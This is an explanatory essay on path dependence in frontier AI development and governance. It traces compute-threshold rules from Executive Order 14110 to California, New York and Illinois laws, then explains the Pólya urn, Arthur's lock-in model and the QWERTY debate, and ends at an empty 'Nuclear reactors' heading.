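# Path dependence and early contingent choices in frontier AI development and governance

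## The question and the events it concerns

Path dependence means that earlier events change which later outcomes are likely. It is relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, because only a few companies build it and governments drafted their first rules for it between 2021 and 2026. If the field is strongly path dependent, early choices by a small number of people, some made in a hurry, may shape it for a long time. Otherwise, competition and technical limits would have led to much the same outcome whoever had been in charge.

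One of those choices was the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on any AI model that they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions, according to the text in the Federal Register (2023). President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but by late 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had laws that define a frontier model by the same number, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Legislators copied the wording too. The California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the order's phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than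 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word.

If Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set its compute threshold at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, or had set no threshold, would the rules for frontier AI look much different today? The same question applies to more important matters, such as which companies came first, who ran them, and which chips and model designs they adopted.

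### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and not the next. Lawmakers want a test that a company can apply before training, when nobody yet knows how capable the model will be. This is one reason the state laws define frontier models by training computation instead of capability. A very capable model trained with relatively little computation is at the frontier in the ordinary sense but may fall outside the California law. The federal government has since adopted a different test. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides what counts as a "covered frontier model" from classified tests of a model's hacking ability.

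Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The abbreviation "FLOPs" causes some confusion because it is used both for this total and for operations per second. A single high-end AI chip of 2023 performed roughly 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, one such chip would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a hundred thousand would need about twelve days.

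In this field, a laboratory is a company or company division that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, or Google DeepMind, which is a division of Google. The term dates from when these were mainly research groups.

Soft law means commitments and guidelines that no court or agency can enforce. One recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on AI safety that six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Soft law sometimes becomes binding law. Before any American law required it, several laboratories had published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators noted this voluntary practice and criticized the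 reporting as uneven. The law made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. |
| January 2014 | Google bought DeepMind. |
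| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, at first a nonprofit. |
| June 2017 | Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI employees, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposed the AI Act. |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT. |
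| October 30, 2023 | Biden signed Executive Order 14110. |
| November 17, 2023 | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive; he was back within five days. |
| June 2024 | The European Union enacted the AI Act, which came into force on August 1. |
| September 29, 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's order. |
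| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law on the same subject. |
| March 27, 2026 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the amended RAISE Act. |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for government access to new models before release. |
| July 6, 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies signed the White House accord. |

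Before 2023, nearly all of these events took place inside companies and research groups. Governments got involved late but then moved quickly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes 2023 as a year in which OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models, while European negotiators rushed to fit generative AI into an act they had begun before ChatGPT existed.

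The mood then changed. Governments held an AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and an AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws. But on June 12, according to CSIS, the federal government issued an export-control directive that barred people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. On the day of the September accord, Trump also signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order requiring the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

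New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Most of the amendments brought it into line with California's law, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### Effect, persistence and foreseeability

People who call an early choice decisive may be making any of three claims: that it had an effect, that the effect lasted, or that someone could have foreseen it at the time. Each claim needs different evidence, and it is easy to prove one and assume the others.

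To say that a choice had an effect is to claim that things would have gone differently without it, and nobody can observe that counterfactual directly. The copied phrase in the state laws is good evidence of where legislators found their wording, but much weaker evidence of what they would have written with nothing to copy. CSIS points out that the American and European rules developed together among an overlapping set of people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing a working group on the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to lead another of the code's groups and co-wrote the report on which California based SB 53. These people would probably have been advising governments even without Biden's order, so some rule based on compute seems likely in any case. The exact figure could more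 easily have been different, since European negotiators had the American number as a benchmark and still set their own threshold at 10^25, ten times lower. Whether the order had an effect therefore depends on whether the outcome in question is the existence of a threshold or its value.

Persistence is how long a difference lasts, and the consequences of a choice can outlast the choice itself. Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months, but its compute threshold outlasted it. Names have proved less durable than contents. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, yet CSIS found that safety and security were still at the core of the state bills. A claim of persistence also needs to specify a time span. A rule that shapes lawmaking for five years is a lasting success by the standards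 of technology policy, but five years is very short for a philosopher who asks which choices made now will still matter in a thousand years.

People could not always have foreseen which early choices would matter. Somebody reading the executive order in 2023 had fair reason to expect its compute threshold to disappear, since the order itself provided for its replacement. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", and the scale of the response surprised its own staff. Foreseeability matters mostly to people who want advice. If the people making a choice could not have known that it would shape the following decade, or could have known that but not which option was better, its importance gave them no reason to choose differently. Foreseeability is also hard to judge fairly in hindsight. Histories of the field include AlexNet because the approach it vindicated went on to succeed, and they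 leave out contest entries that looked just as promising in 2012.

The answers can differ for the same event. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had an obvious immediate effect, and everyone involved knew it mattered a good deal. It is less clear whether the effect lasted. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", and no later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has revived the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, later amendments might have narrowed it too, as they did New York's law. The number set as the compute threshold, by contrast, has plainly survived, which few people would have predicted in 2023, but it remains uncertain how much difference it made.

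### Two starting points

Some people expect early choices to matter greatly in frontier AI. The field has few decision-makers, so one person's judgment does not average out against thousands of others. It is also young enough that a first attempt at a rule or a design often has no established rival. The philosopher Jedlička (2026) defends a broader version of this view in *Why do we need social singularity?* He disputes forecasts in which AI gradually takes over from people without serious resistance, arguing that institutions, interests and the meanings people attach to a technology help determine how it develops. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through. People also decided to open the door by making the invention.

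Others expect competition and technical facts to determine most of the outcome. If one laboratory holds back a profitable product, a rival will release something similar. If a method works much better than the alternatives, several teams will find it or copy it within a few years, and limited supplies of chips and electricity constrain all of them. On this view, the founding of OpenAI in 2015 may have determined which company released powerful language models, and perhaps in which year, but not whether they would be developed.

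Jedlička treats the extreme form of this position as technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. He also describes a weaker form, in which society influences technology in return but technical momentum dominates. He rejects both, but grants that determinists are right to insist on hard physical constraints. Someone could doubt the importance of early choices without accepting even the weaker form, if they thought that commercial pressure, a social force, would have pushed different founders and governments towards similar decisions.

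Part of the disagreement is about method. Jedlička contrasts research that looks for general laws and measurable trends with research that studies singular events, and he thinks AI forecasters rely too heavily on trends. Researchers on each side tend to collect the kind of evidence that favours their own view. A chart of training compute over fifteen years shows a fairly smooth curve in which no individual's decisions are visible, while an account of OpenAI in November 2023 describes what a handful of board members decided over a few days.

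Events in 2026 gave both camps evidence to cite. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, an administration that had steadily opposed regulation then began to consider government review of the most capable models before release. The model's capability put review on the administration's agenda despite its political preference, but politics seems to have determined the form review took. The resulting order, issued in June, set up a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Another president faced with the same model might well have made the review compulsory.

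Requirements for outside audits are harder to interpret. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's first version of the RAISE Act also had one, but it was removed amid fierce opposition. Illinois, however, made audits compulsory in a bill that OpenAI endorsed, which makes it harder to attribute the results in California and New York to steady industry pressure. The states' decisions were also not independent, since New York rewrote its law to match California's. AI laboratories influence one another too, because they hire each other's staff and read each other's papers. When they arrive at the same design or policy, that is weaker evidence that nothing else would have worked than if they had never been in contact.

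## What path dependence means

The claim that history matters is too vague to test, because everything has some earlier cause and so no finding could count against it. People can accept it whether they think the founding of OpenAI determined the whole later course of AI or changed little. The economic historian Paul David (2000) complained in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that writers often used "history matters" and "path dependence" interchangeably without defining either. The political scientist Scott Page (2006) wrote in *Path Dependence* that the term had spread so widely that it "no longer provides any analytic leverage". He proposed formal definitions so that evidence could support or refute claims of path dependence.

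### Outcomes and long-run results

Page models a process that produces one outcome in each period. The next outcome is a function of history, x(t+1) = G(h(t)), where h(t) is the history up to period t. The function can be random, in which case history changes the odds without fixing the result, and it can change over time. A process is outcome-dependent if the outcome in a period depends on earlier outcomes (Page also counts dependence on the date alone). It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on earlier outcomes. Outcomes can keep changing in equilibrium, as when two parties take turns in office forever, each in power half the time.

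Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, because the long run is made up of individual periods, but the reverse is not true. Page's example is the settlement of the American West, assuming it was as unstoppable as politicians of the 1840s meant by "manifest destiny". Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had gone in the previous three years, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California with or without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. An earlier draft, *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005), states generally that the past can affect what happens in every period and still "not matter in the long run".

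Early events can change the odds of later ones without changing the long-run outcome. For example, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds a ball of the opposite colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds one red and two blue, so the next ball is blue with probability 2/3. Every draw changes the odds for the next one. But the majority colour is drawn more often, and each of those draws adds a ball of the other colour, so the share of red always approaches one half.

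Even a very weak correction can eventually erase an early imbalance. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes an urn in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the opposite colour. The share of red still tends to one half, but the paper's growth rates imply that the expected imbalance in shares halves only when the number of draws has multiplied by about 10^150. The effect of an early accident in such an urn disappears in the long run but remains large over any period that a person could care about, so anyone who predicts that a difference will disappear should also say when.

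Page uses the Ergodic Theorem, a result from probability theory, to show what a claim of equilibrium dependence requires. Suppose a process has a finite number of possible states, the chances of moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, even if the route is unlikely. Such a process has only one long-run distribution, whatever happened at the start. Anyone who says that history matters in the long run must therefore explain which of these conditions fails. In AI the chances clearly change, as chips get cheaper and public worry rises or falls. This makes equilibrium dependence possible but does not establish it, because changes that would have happened anyway could push every possible history towards the same result.

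David defines path dependence by the failure of these conditions. Path-dependent processes are "non-ergodic", and so "unable to shake free of their history". He also gives a positive definition, under which a process is path dependent if its own history changes its long-run distribution. He illustrates this with absorbing states, which a process can enter but never leave. If there is only one absorbing state and the process can always reach it, the process ends there whatever route it takes. David calls such a process "pre-destined", even though chance governs each step. If there are two or more absorbing states, chance events along the way can decide which one the process ends in. David's path dependence is therefore close to Page's equilibrium dependence and much narrower than outcome dependence.

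### State, set and order

Page also classifies processes by how much of the past someone would need to know to predict the next outcome. When the current state is enough, Page calls the process state dependent. For example, if the Federal Reserve set interest rates by a fixed rule based only on current inflation, any two histories that led to the same inflation would lead to the same rate.

In other cases, the set of past events matters but their order does not. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path". He imagines jurors who announce their opinions one after another. The process is phat-dependent if each juror is swayed only by the number of guilty and not-guilty votes so far. Page calls it path-dependent only if the order matters too, for example because jurors also care who spoke first. The term "path dependence" is usually used more broadly, to cover all of these cases.

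### The Pólya urn

The standard model of path dependence is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, two of the three balls are then red, so the chance of drawing red rises from one half to two thirds. Economists use the urn to represent increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

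The share of red settles down as the urn fills, because each new ball changes it less, but chance determines where it settles. According to Pemantle, if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. A share between 10 and 20 percent is as likely as one between 50 and 60 percent. Someone who emptied the urn and started again would almost certainly get a different final share, so the process is equilibrium-dependent.

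The effect of a single draw is easy to calculate because the share of red is a martingale (*Variations on Reinforced Random Walks*, 2023), meaning that its expected value after the next draw equals its current value. If three of five balls are red, the next draw raises the share to 4/6 with probability 3/5 and lowers it to 3/6 with probability 2/5, which averages to 3/5. The expected final share therefore always equals the current share.

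Suppose someone forces the nth draw to be red instead of blue. The urn then holds n + 2 balls, one of which is red when it would have been blue, so the expected final share of red rises by 1/(n+2). That is 1/3 for the first draw, 1/12 for the tenth, and 1/102 for the hundredth. An event's leverage, meaning how much changing it would change the final result, is much greater at the beginning.

### Correlation and leverage

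Historians can't force a draw, so they are more like someone who watches thousands of these urns and records the colour of a particular draw and the final share of red in each. Among urns where the first draw was red, the final share of red averages 2/3. The average is also 2/3 among urns where the hundredth draw was red, or the millionth. Every draw therefore looks equally important when judged by its correlation with the final share.

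| Draw | Expected final share if someone forces red | Expected final share if someone forces blue | Expected final share after merely seeing red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 66.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 10th | 54.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 100th | 50.5% | 49.5% | 66.7% |

Seeing red on the hundredth draw is informative because a red ball is more likely to come from an urn that is already mostly red. Urns that produce red on that draw contain an average of 67 red balls out of 101 just before it and 68 out of 102, or 2/3, just after. Nearly all of the difference between these urns and an average one therefore existed before the draw. Forcing a red draw and seeing one give the same answer only for the first draw, because all the urns start with the same contents.

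Pemantle explains that, among all the urns with a given final share of red, the draws behave like independent tosses of a coin that comes up red with a probability equal to that share. Each toss is equally good evidence of the coin's bias, which also explains why the timing of a draw makes no difference to an observer.

*Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) studies interference of this kind using an urn with two compartments, each holding black and white balls. A hidden mechanism draws a ball from each compartment and reports only the colour of the left ball and whether the two match. The experimenter then adds to each compartment a ball of the colour drawn from it. After a long run of black pairs, both compartments are probably mostly black. If somebody then secretly swaps the drawn left ball for a white one, a mismatch becomes likely, because the right ball is probably still black. Unlike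 the earlier draws, the swapped ball is not evidence of what the urn contains, but it still affects later draws because the experimenter, unaware of the swap, adds a white ball to the left compartment.

Social scientists have the same difficulty with people. Joey jumps off a bridge, and then his friend Ian does. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because both like thrills, in which case Ian might have jumped anyway. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) proves that observation alone cannot in general separate influence from hidden similarity. Researchers also need strong assumptions or enough knowledge of the case to rule out the similarity. Similarly, if AI laboratories that win large government contracts tend to dominate ten years later, the contracts may have helped them, or governments may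 have chosen laboratories that were already well ahead.

### Why order drops out of the urn

Early draws in the Pólya urn have the most leverage, but this is compatible with Page's point that the order of draws does not matter. The probabilities for the fifth draw depend only on how many balls of each colour the first four added. Three reds and a blue, in any order, leave four red balls and two blue. The possible orders are also equally likely. The probability of three reds followed by a blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20, and that of a blue followed by three reds is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, also 1/20.

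An early draw affects the final mix more than a late one only because more draws come after it. Forcing the first draw to be red instead of blue leads, on average, to 34 more red balls after a hundred draws. One is the ball added immediately, and the other 33 come from later draws that the first one made more likely to be red. A record of all hundred draws already includes those later draws, and knowing their order wouldn't help anyone predict the next one.

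This limits the urn as a model of history. Page doubts that a biography of George Washington would explain equally well why he freed his slaves if someone read its pages in random order, and he thinks historians usually care a great deal about sequence. In the urn, a red draw adds one ball whatever came before it, but the effect of a real event often depends on what has already happened. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, instead of nineteen months afterwards, the Commission would probably have written a different draft, even though the same events would have occurred.

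Order does matter in some other urns. Page describes one in which the number of balls added for each past draw keeps growing, so that the first draw determines the colour of about half of all the balls added, the second about a quarter, and so on. He also cautions that order may matter in the real cases the Pólya urn is used to illustrate, even though it does not matter in the urn itself, because the urn may be the wrong model for them.

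### Chaos and inertia

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who are critics of path dependence, compared it to chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start of a deterministic process grows into a very large one, as when a butterfly's wings set off a distant hurricane. David calls this comparison incorrect, and Page lists it among the common misunderstandings. A chaotic system restarted from exactly the same point would follow exactly the same course, but two Pólya urns with the same first ten draws can still end up far apart, because early draws only shift the odds. Page's real-world example is the common law, in which judges give weight to precedent but sometimes overturn it, so one overturned precedent doesn't prove that early rulings had no influence.

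Inertia just means that something changes slowly. A company may keep using old chips because replacing them is expensive, but if it buys whatever is best once they wear out, its original choice has no lasting effect. The choice of a railway gauge, the distance between the rails, can have a lasting effect. *Path dependence*, an article on the Economic History Association's website, notes that a gauge easily outlasts every piece of equipment that uses it. New railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another.

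The past can also matter where there is hardly any inertia. Page's example is pest control. Exterminators want to kill the pests that survived earlier methods, so they choose a next method that differs from the previous ones.

### Two claims about one laboratory

Suppose someone says that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the course of AI. As a claim of outcome dependence, this means that the next few years would have gone differently without the release. Rival companies might have released their own chatbots later, for example, and European negotiators might have been in less of a hurry to write rules for generative AI. Records of what rivals were planning in autumn 2022 would help test this. If several were about to release something similar, the claim would be weaker, or would be only that the release made things happen a few months sooner.

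Equilibrium dependence would mean that OpenAI's release left the industry or its rules different long after everyone had had time to respond. There might be fewer leading companies, for example, or different terms for releasing models. Anyone who claims this has to identify what keeps the difference from fading. Evidence that rivals reacted quickly in 2023 does not do that. It would also not be enough to show that OpenAI was still a leading laboratory many years later, because the release may have been a sign that the company already had the staff, money and computing power to stay near the front.

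## How an early lead can become permanent

The usual explanation for a lasting early lead is increasing returns, where each adopter makes an option more attractive to the next, so the lead grows. In many markets, adoption has the opposite effect. The economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives the example of hydroelectric power. Builders use the best dam sites first, so each further dam produces more expensive electricity. Buyers then turn to other sources, which corrects an early rush into dams.

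### Where increasing returns come from

Fixed costs are the simplest reason an early lead can become permanent. If a program costs $100 million to develop and $1 to deliver to each customer, the cost per customer is $101 with a million customers and $2 with a hundred million. The company with more customers can charge less, which brings in more customers.

Learning has a similar effect. Manufacturers find cheaper methods as they produce more, and users discover faults that designers then correct. Arthur notes that supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once engineers had experience of flying them. But competitors can often copy what a company learns, so learning may give a lasting advantage to a technology without giving one to any particular company.

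Network effects occur when a product is more useful to each person because others use it too. A railway gains from having the same gauge as its neighbours. The benefit can also be indirect, as when video rental shops stocked more films in the format most of their customers used.

Expectations can strengthen an early lead. People who will benefit from having the same system as everyone else buy the one they expect to win, and their purchases help it win. Arthur thought such expectations could become self-fulfilling even when people had very little reason for them.

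Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that if several firms had increasing returns, the market would go to whichever got a good start, as the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* recounts. Marshall could not determine which firm that would be. Arthur later solved this problem by treating market growth as a series of random events and calculating the odds.

### Arthur's model

The best-known version of the model is in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Page reports in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that the paper has more than 13,000 citations. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Customers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each chooses whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment. They cannot wait, and they keep what they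 choose. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract early customers.

Half of the customers (type R) naturally prefer technology A, and half (type S) naturally prefer technology B. Their payoffs also depend on nA and nB, the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology.

| Customer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type R | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
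| Type S | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

The natural preferences mean that aR is greater than bR and bS is greater than aS. The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds to the payoff, and returns are increasing if both are positive.

Suppose customers get a benefit of 20 from the technology they naturally prefer and 11 from the other, plus 2 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. Type S customers naturally prefer B. If A leads by four adopters when one of them arrives, the lead is worth 8 to her, less than the extra 9 she gets from B, so she buys B. If A leads by five, the lead is worth 10 and she buys A. From then on both types buy A, each purchase lengthens the lead, and B never gets another customer. Lock-in is when newcomers adopt the leading option whatever they would otherwise have preferred.

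In general, type S customers switch to A when its lead exceeds (bS − aS)/s, and type R customers switch to B when its lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r. In the example, both of these lock-in barriers are at a lead of 5. If each earlier adopter added 0.46 instead of 2, they would be at a lead of 20.

Between the barriers, each type R customer raises A's lead by one and each type S customer lowers it by one. Arthur imagines an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which customers will arrive. To this observer, the lead is a random walk, equally likely to move up or down with each customer until it reaches a barrier. It will almost certainly reach one, after an average of 25 customers with barriers at ±5, or 400 with barriers at ±20. The order of arrivals can decide the winner. If five type R customers come first and five type S customers follow, all ten buy A. If the same ten customers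 alternate by type, each product gets five buyers and either could still win.

A's chance of winning is easy to calculate when the two types are equally common. If A currently leads by x, and the barriers are at nS for A and nR for B, then

P(A wins from x) = (x − nR)/(nS − nR).

With barriers at ±5, A has a 50% chance of reaching its barrier first from an even start and a 70% chance with a lead of two. With barriers at ±20, the same lead raises its chance from 50% to only 55%.

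A single customer can therefore greatly affect which technology wins. With barriers at ±5, replacing one type R customer with a type S customer lowers A's lead by two and its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Each draw in the Pólya urn affects the outcome less than the one before, but in Arthur's model a late accident can matter as much as an early one until one technology locks in. After that, further choices have no effect on the outcome.

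The odds change if one technology has more natural supporters. Let p be the share of customers who prefer A and q the share who prefer B. When the two shares differ, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix to a simulation paper, gives A's chance as

P(A wins from x) = (1 − (q/p)^(x − nR)) / (1 − (q/p)^(nS − nR)).

| Starting position | A's chance with barriers at ±5 | A's chance with barriers at ±20 |
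| --- | --- | --- |
| Level, 50% prefer A | 50% | 50% |
| A leads by two, 50% prefer A | 70% | 55% |
| Level, 55% prefer A | 73% | 98% |
| A trails by two, 55% prefer A | 52% | 97% |

Luck matters most when increasing returns are strong and the options are close in merit. When returns are strong, a small lead can lock in a technology before the majority's preference has had much time to show. When they are weaker, the option preferred by even a small majority nearly always wins, and a bad start makes little difference. Attributing a technology's success to an early accident therefore requires evidence of how strong the returns were and how evenly people were divided, not just evidence that returns were increasing.

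Lock-in also changes what governments can do. When A's lead reaches five, a type S customer gains only 1 by choosing A over B, so a small subsidy for B would change her choice. A hundred customers later, the gain is 201. Arthur warns that once a technology is well ahead, small subsidies to its rival achieve nothing, while a subsidy large enough to work may drive the leader out instead of restoring a balance.

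These results depend on returns that keep rising. Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if users eventually learn all there is to learn about both. They can also share it if each suits different conditions. Ring and mule cotton-spinning machines coexisted into the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton grades and mills had access to different grades.

### The QWERTY dispute

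Arthur's model shows how an inferior technology could win. Economists have argued about whether this has actually happened, mostly using typewriters as their example.

Christopher Latham Sholes spent years rearranging the keys of an early typewriter so that its typebars would clash less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics completed what became the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to clash, and the home row of their "Ideal" keyboard held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving towards QWERTY.

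David attributes the lock-in to touch typing, a method developed in the late 1880s for Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most offices had. He identifies three conditions for the lock-in. First, the keyboard and the typist's training had to match, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Second, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. Third, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change theirs at little cost, so manufacturers adapted to typists.

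David also claimed that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a different keyboard in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on it recovered the cost within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's design. They cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at only two to six percent. They also pointed out that typists on other keyboards had won speed contests, so one famous victory for QWERTY could hardly have settled the matter. The economic historian Douglas Puffert accepts that they showed the experiments behind David's claim were dubious.

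Puffert replies that this leaves David's account of how QWERTY won largely intact. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of rival typewriters could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that the makers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sholes himself kept designing keyboards he considered more efficient than QWERTY, and applied to patent one in 1889, the year before he died.

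QWERTY is therefore a fairly good example of an early choice that lasted, but not of a costly mistake. Computers have since weakened one part of the lock-in by letting anyone switch to Dvorak's layout in the settings without buying a new machine, but few people switch. This fits the view that the gain is too small to justify retraining, although people who switch also still have to use QWERTY on other people's keyboards.

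### Three degrees of path dependence

Part of the quarrel was about words. David and Arthur used "lock-in" for any stable outcome, good or bad. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, used it for being stuck with something worse than a known and affordable alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, had already distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

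- First-degree path dependence is harmless. An early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better.
- Second-degree path dependence is regrettable but unforeseeable. An alternative turns out to have been better, though nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third-degree path dependence is avoidable. People had a better option and enough information to choose it, or could still profitably switch, but they do not.

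Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate three kinds of path dependence with the contest between two videotape formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax. If the formats were equally good, VHS's victory was harmless. If Betamax later proved better in ways nobody could have predicted, the outcome was regrettable. If most buyers already preferred Betamax, but each bought VHS because they did not know that others agreed, the mistake was avoidable. Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS actually won because its larger cassette allowed longer recordings, which consumers wanted.

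They argue that only avoidable mistakes contradict the standard economic view that people will find and take opportunities for gain. They consider such mistakes unlikely to last, and criticise another of Arthur's examples to show why. In this example, all customers have the same tastes. Technology A gives the first customer a payoff of 10, and each later customer another 0.1 per earlier adopter. Technology B starts at only 4 but improves by 0.3 per adopter. Each customer in turn chooses A, although everyone after the first thirty adopters would be better off with B if they had all chosen it.

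If someone owned B, however, they could pay early customers to take it. On these numbers, subsidies totalling about 63 would persuade the first twenty, if nobody subsidised A in response. After that, customers would choose B without a subsidy, and its owner could recover the money by charging later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis mention patents, and land ownership in the case of competing cities, as ways to profit from correcting a bad start.

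This remedy requires somebody to know how good B will become. Puffert replies that such foresight is rare for new and unproven technologies, and that Arthur and David were mostly concerned with cases where nobody had it. A mistake that nobody could have foreseen may still do a lot of damage. David also objected that critics had misunderstood what path dependence implies for policy. Puffert adds that path dependence can decide who profits even when it does not reduce efficiency. For example, it could matter a great deal whether Google or OpenAI came to dominate AI, even if their models were equally good.

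### When increasing returns are not the cause

Page questions the link between increasing returns and path dependence. He shows with two urns that a process can have either without the other.

Early events can have lasting effects even without increasing returns. Suppose an urn starts with one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown add each other in the same way. No colour has increasing returns, because drawing it makes it less likely to come up next time. But if red and maroon are counted as one colour, and green and brown as another, this is a Pólya urn, in which early draws affect the final mix. Complementary choices can have the same result, for example if each new institution encourages others that suit it.

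Increasing returns are not sufficient either. Page's other urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour, while drawing a brown ball adds two brown balls in the first round, four in the second, six in the third, and so on. Both colours have increasing returns. A maroon draw in the first round, for example, raises the chance of another from 1/3 to 2/5. But the urn always ends up almost entirely brown, whatever happens early on.

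Page thinks that petrol cars resembled the brown balls. Electric cars outsold them at first, and the electric, steam and petrol industries all had increasing returns. But drivers could carry petrol in a can, and most Americans lived in the countryside, far from any electricity supply. He says that if history ran a million times, petrol would win almost every time. Arthur was less sure. He thought that petrol had gained a small lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and that steam might have been preferable if manufacturers had developed it properly. Page's argument is strongest against electric cars, whose disadvantage in the countryside did not depend on which manufacturer started well. It applies less to steam cars, which also ran on fuel that people could carry.

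Page also argues that QWERTY's path dependence arose because each sale hurt other keyboards. If each sale had only made QWERTY more attractive, rival keyboards could have spread too. But a buyer rarely needed a second typewriter, and each new QWERTY machine gave typists less reason to learn another layout. It is therefore worth asking how the leader's growth hurts its rivals in any supposed lock-in, including one to Nvidia's software for AI chips.

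### Nuclear reactors

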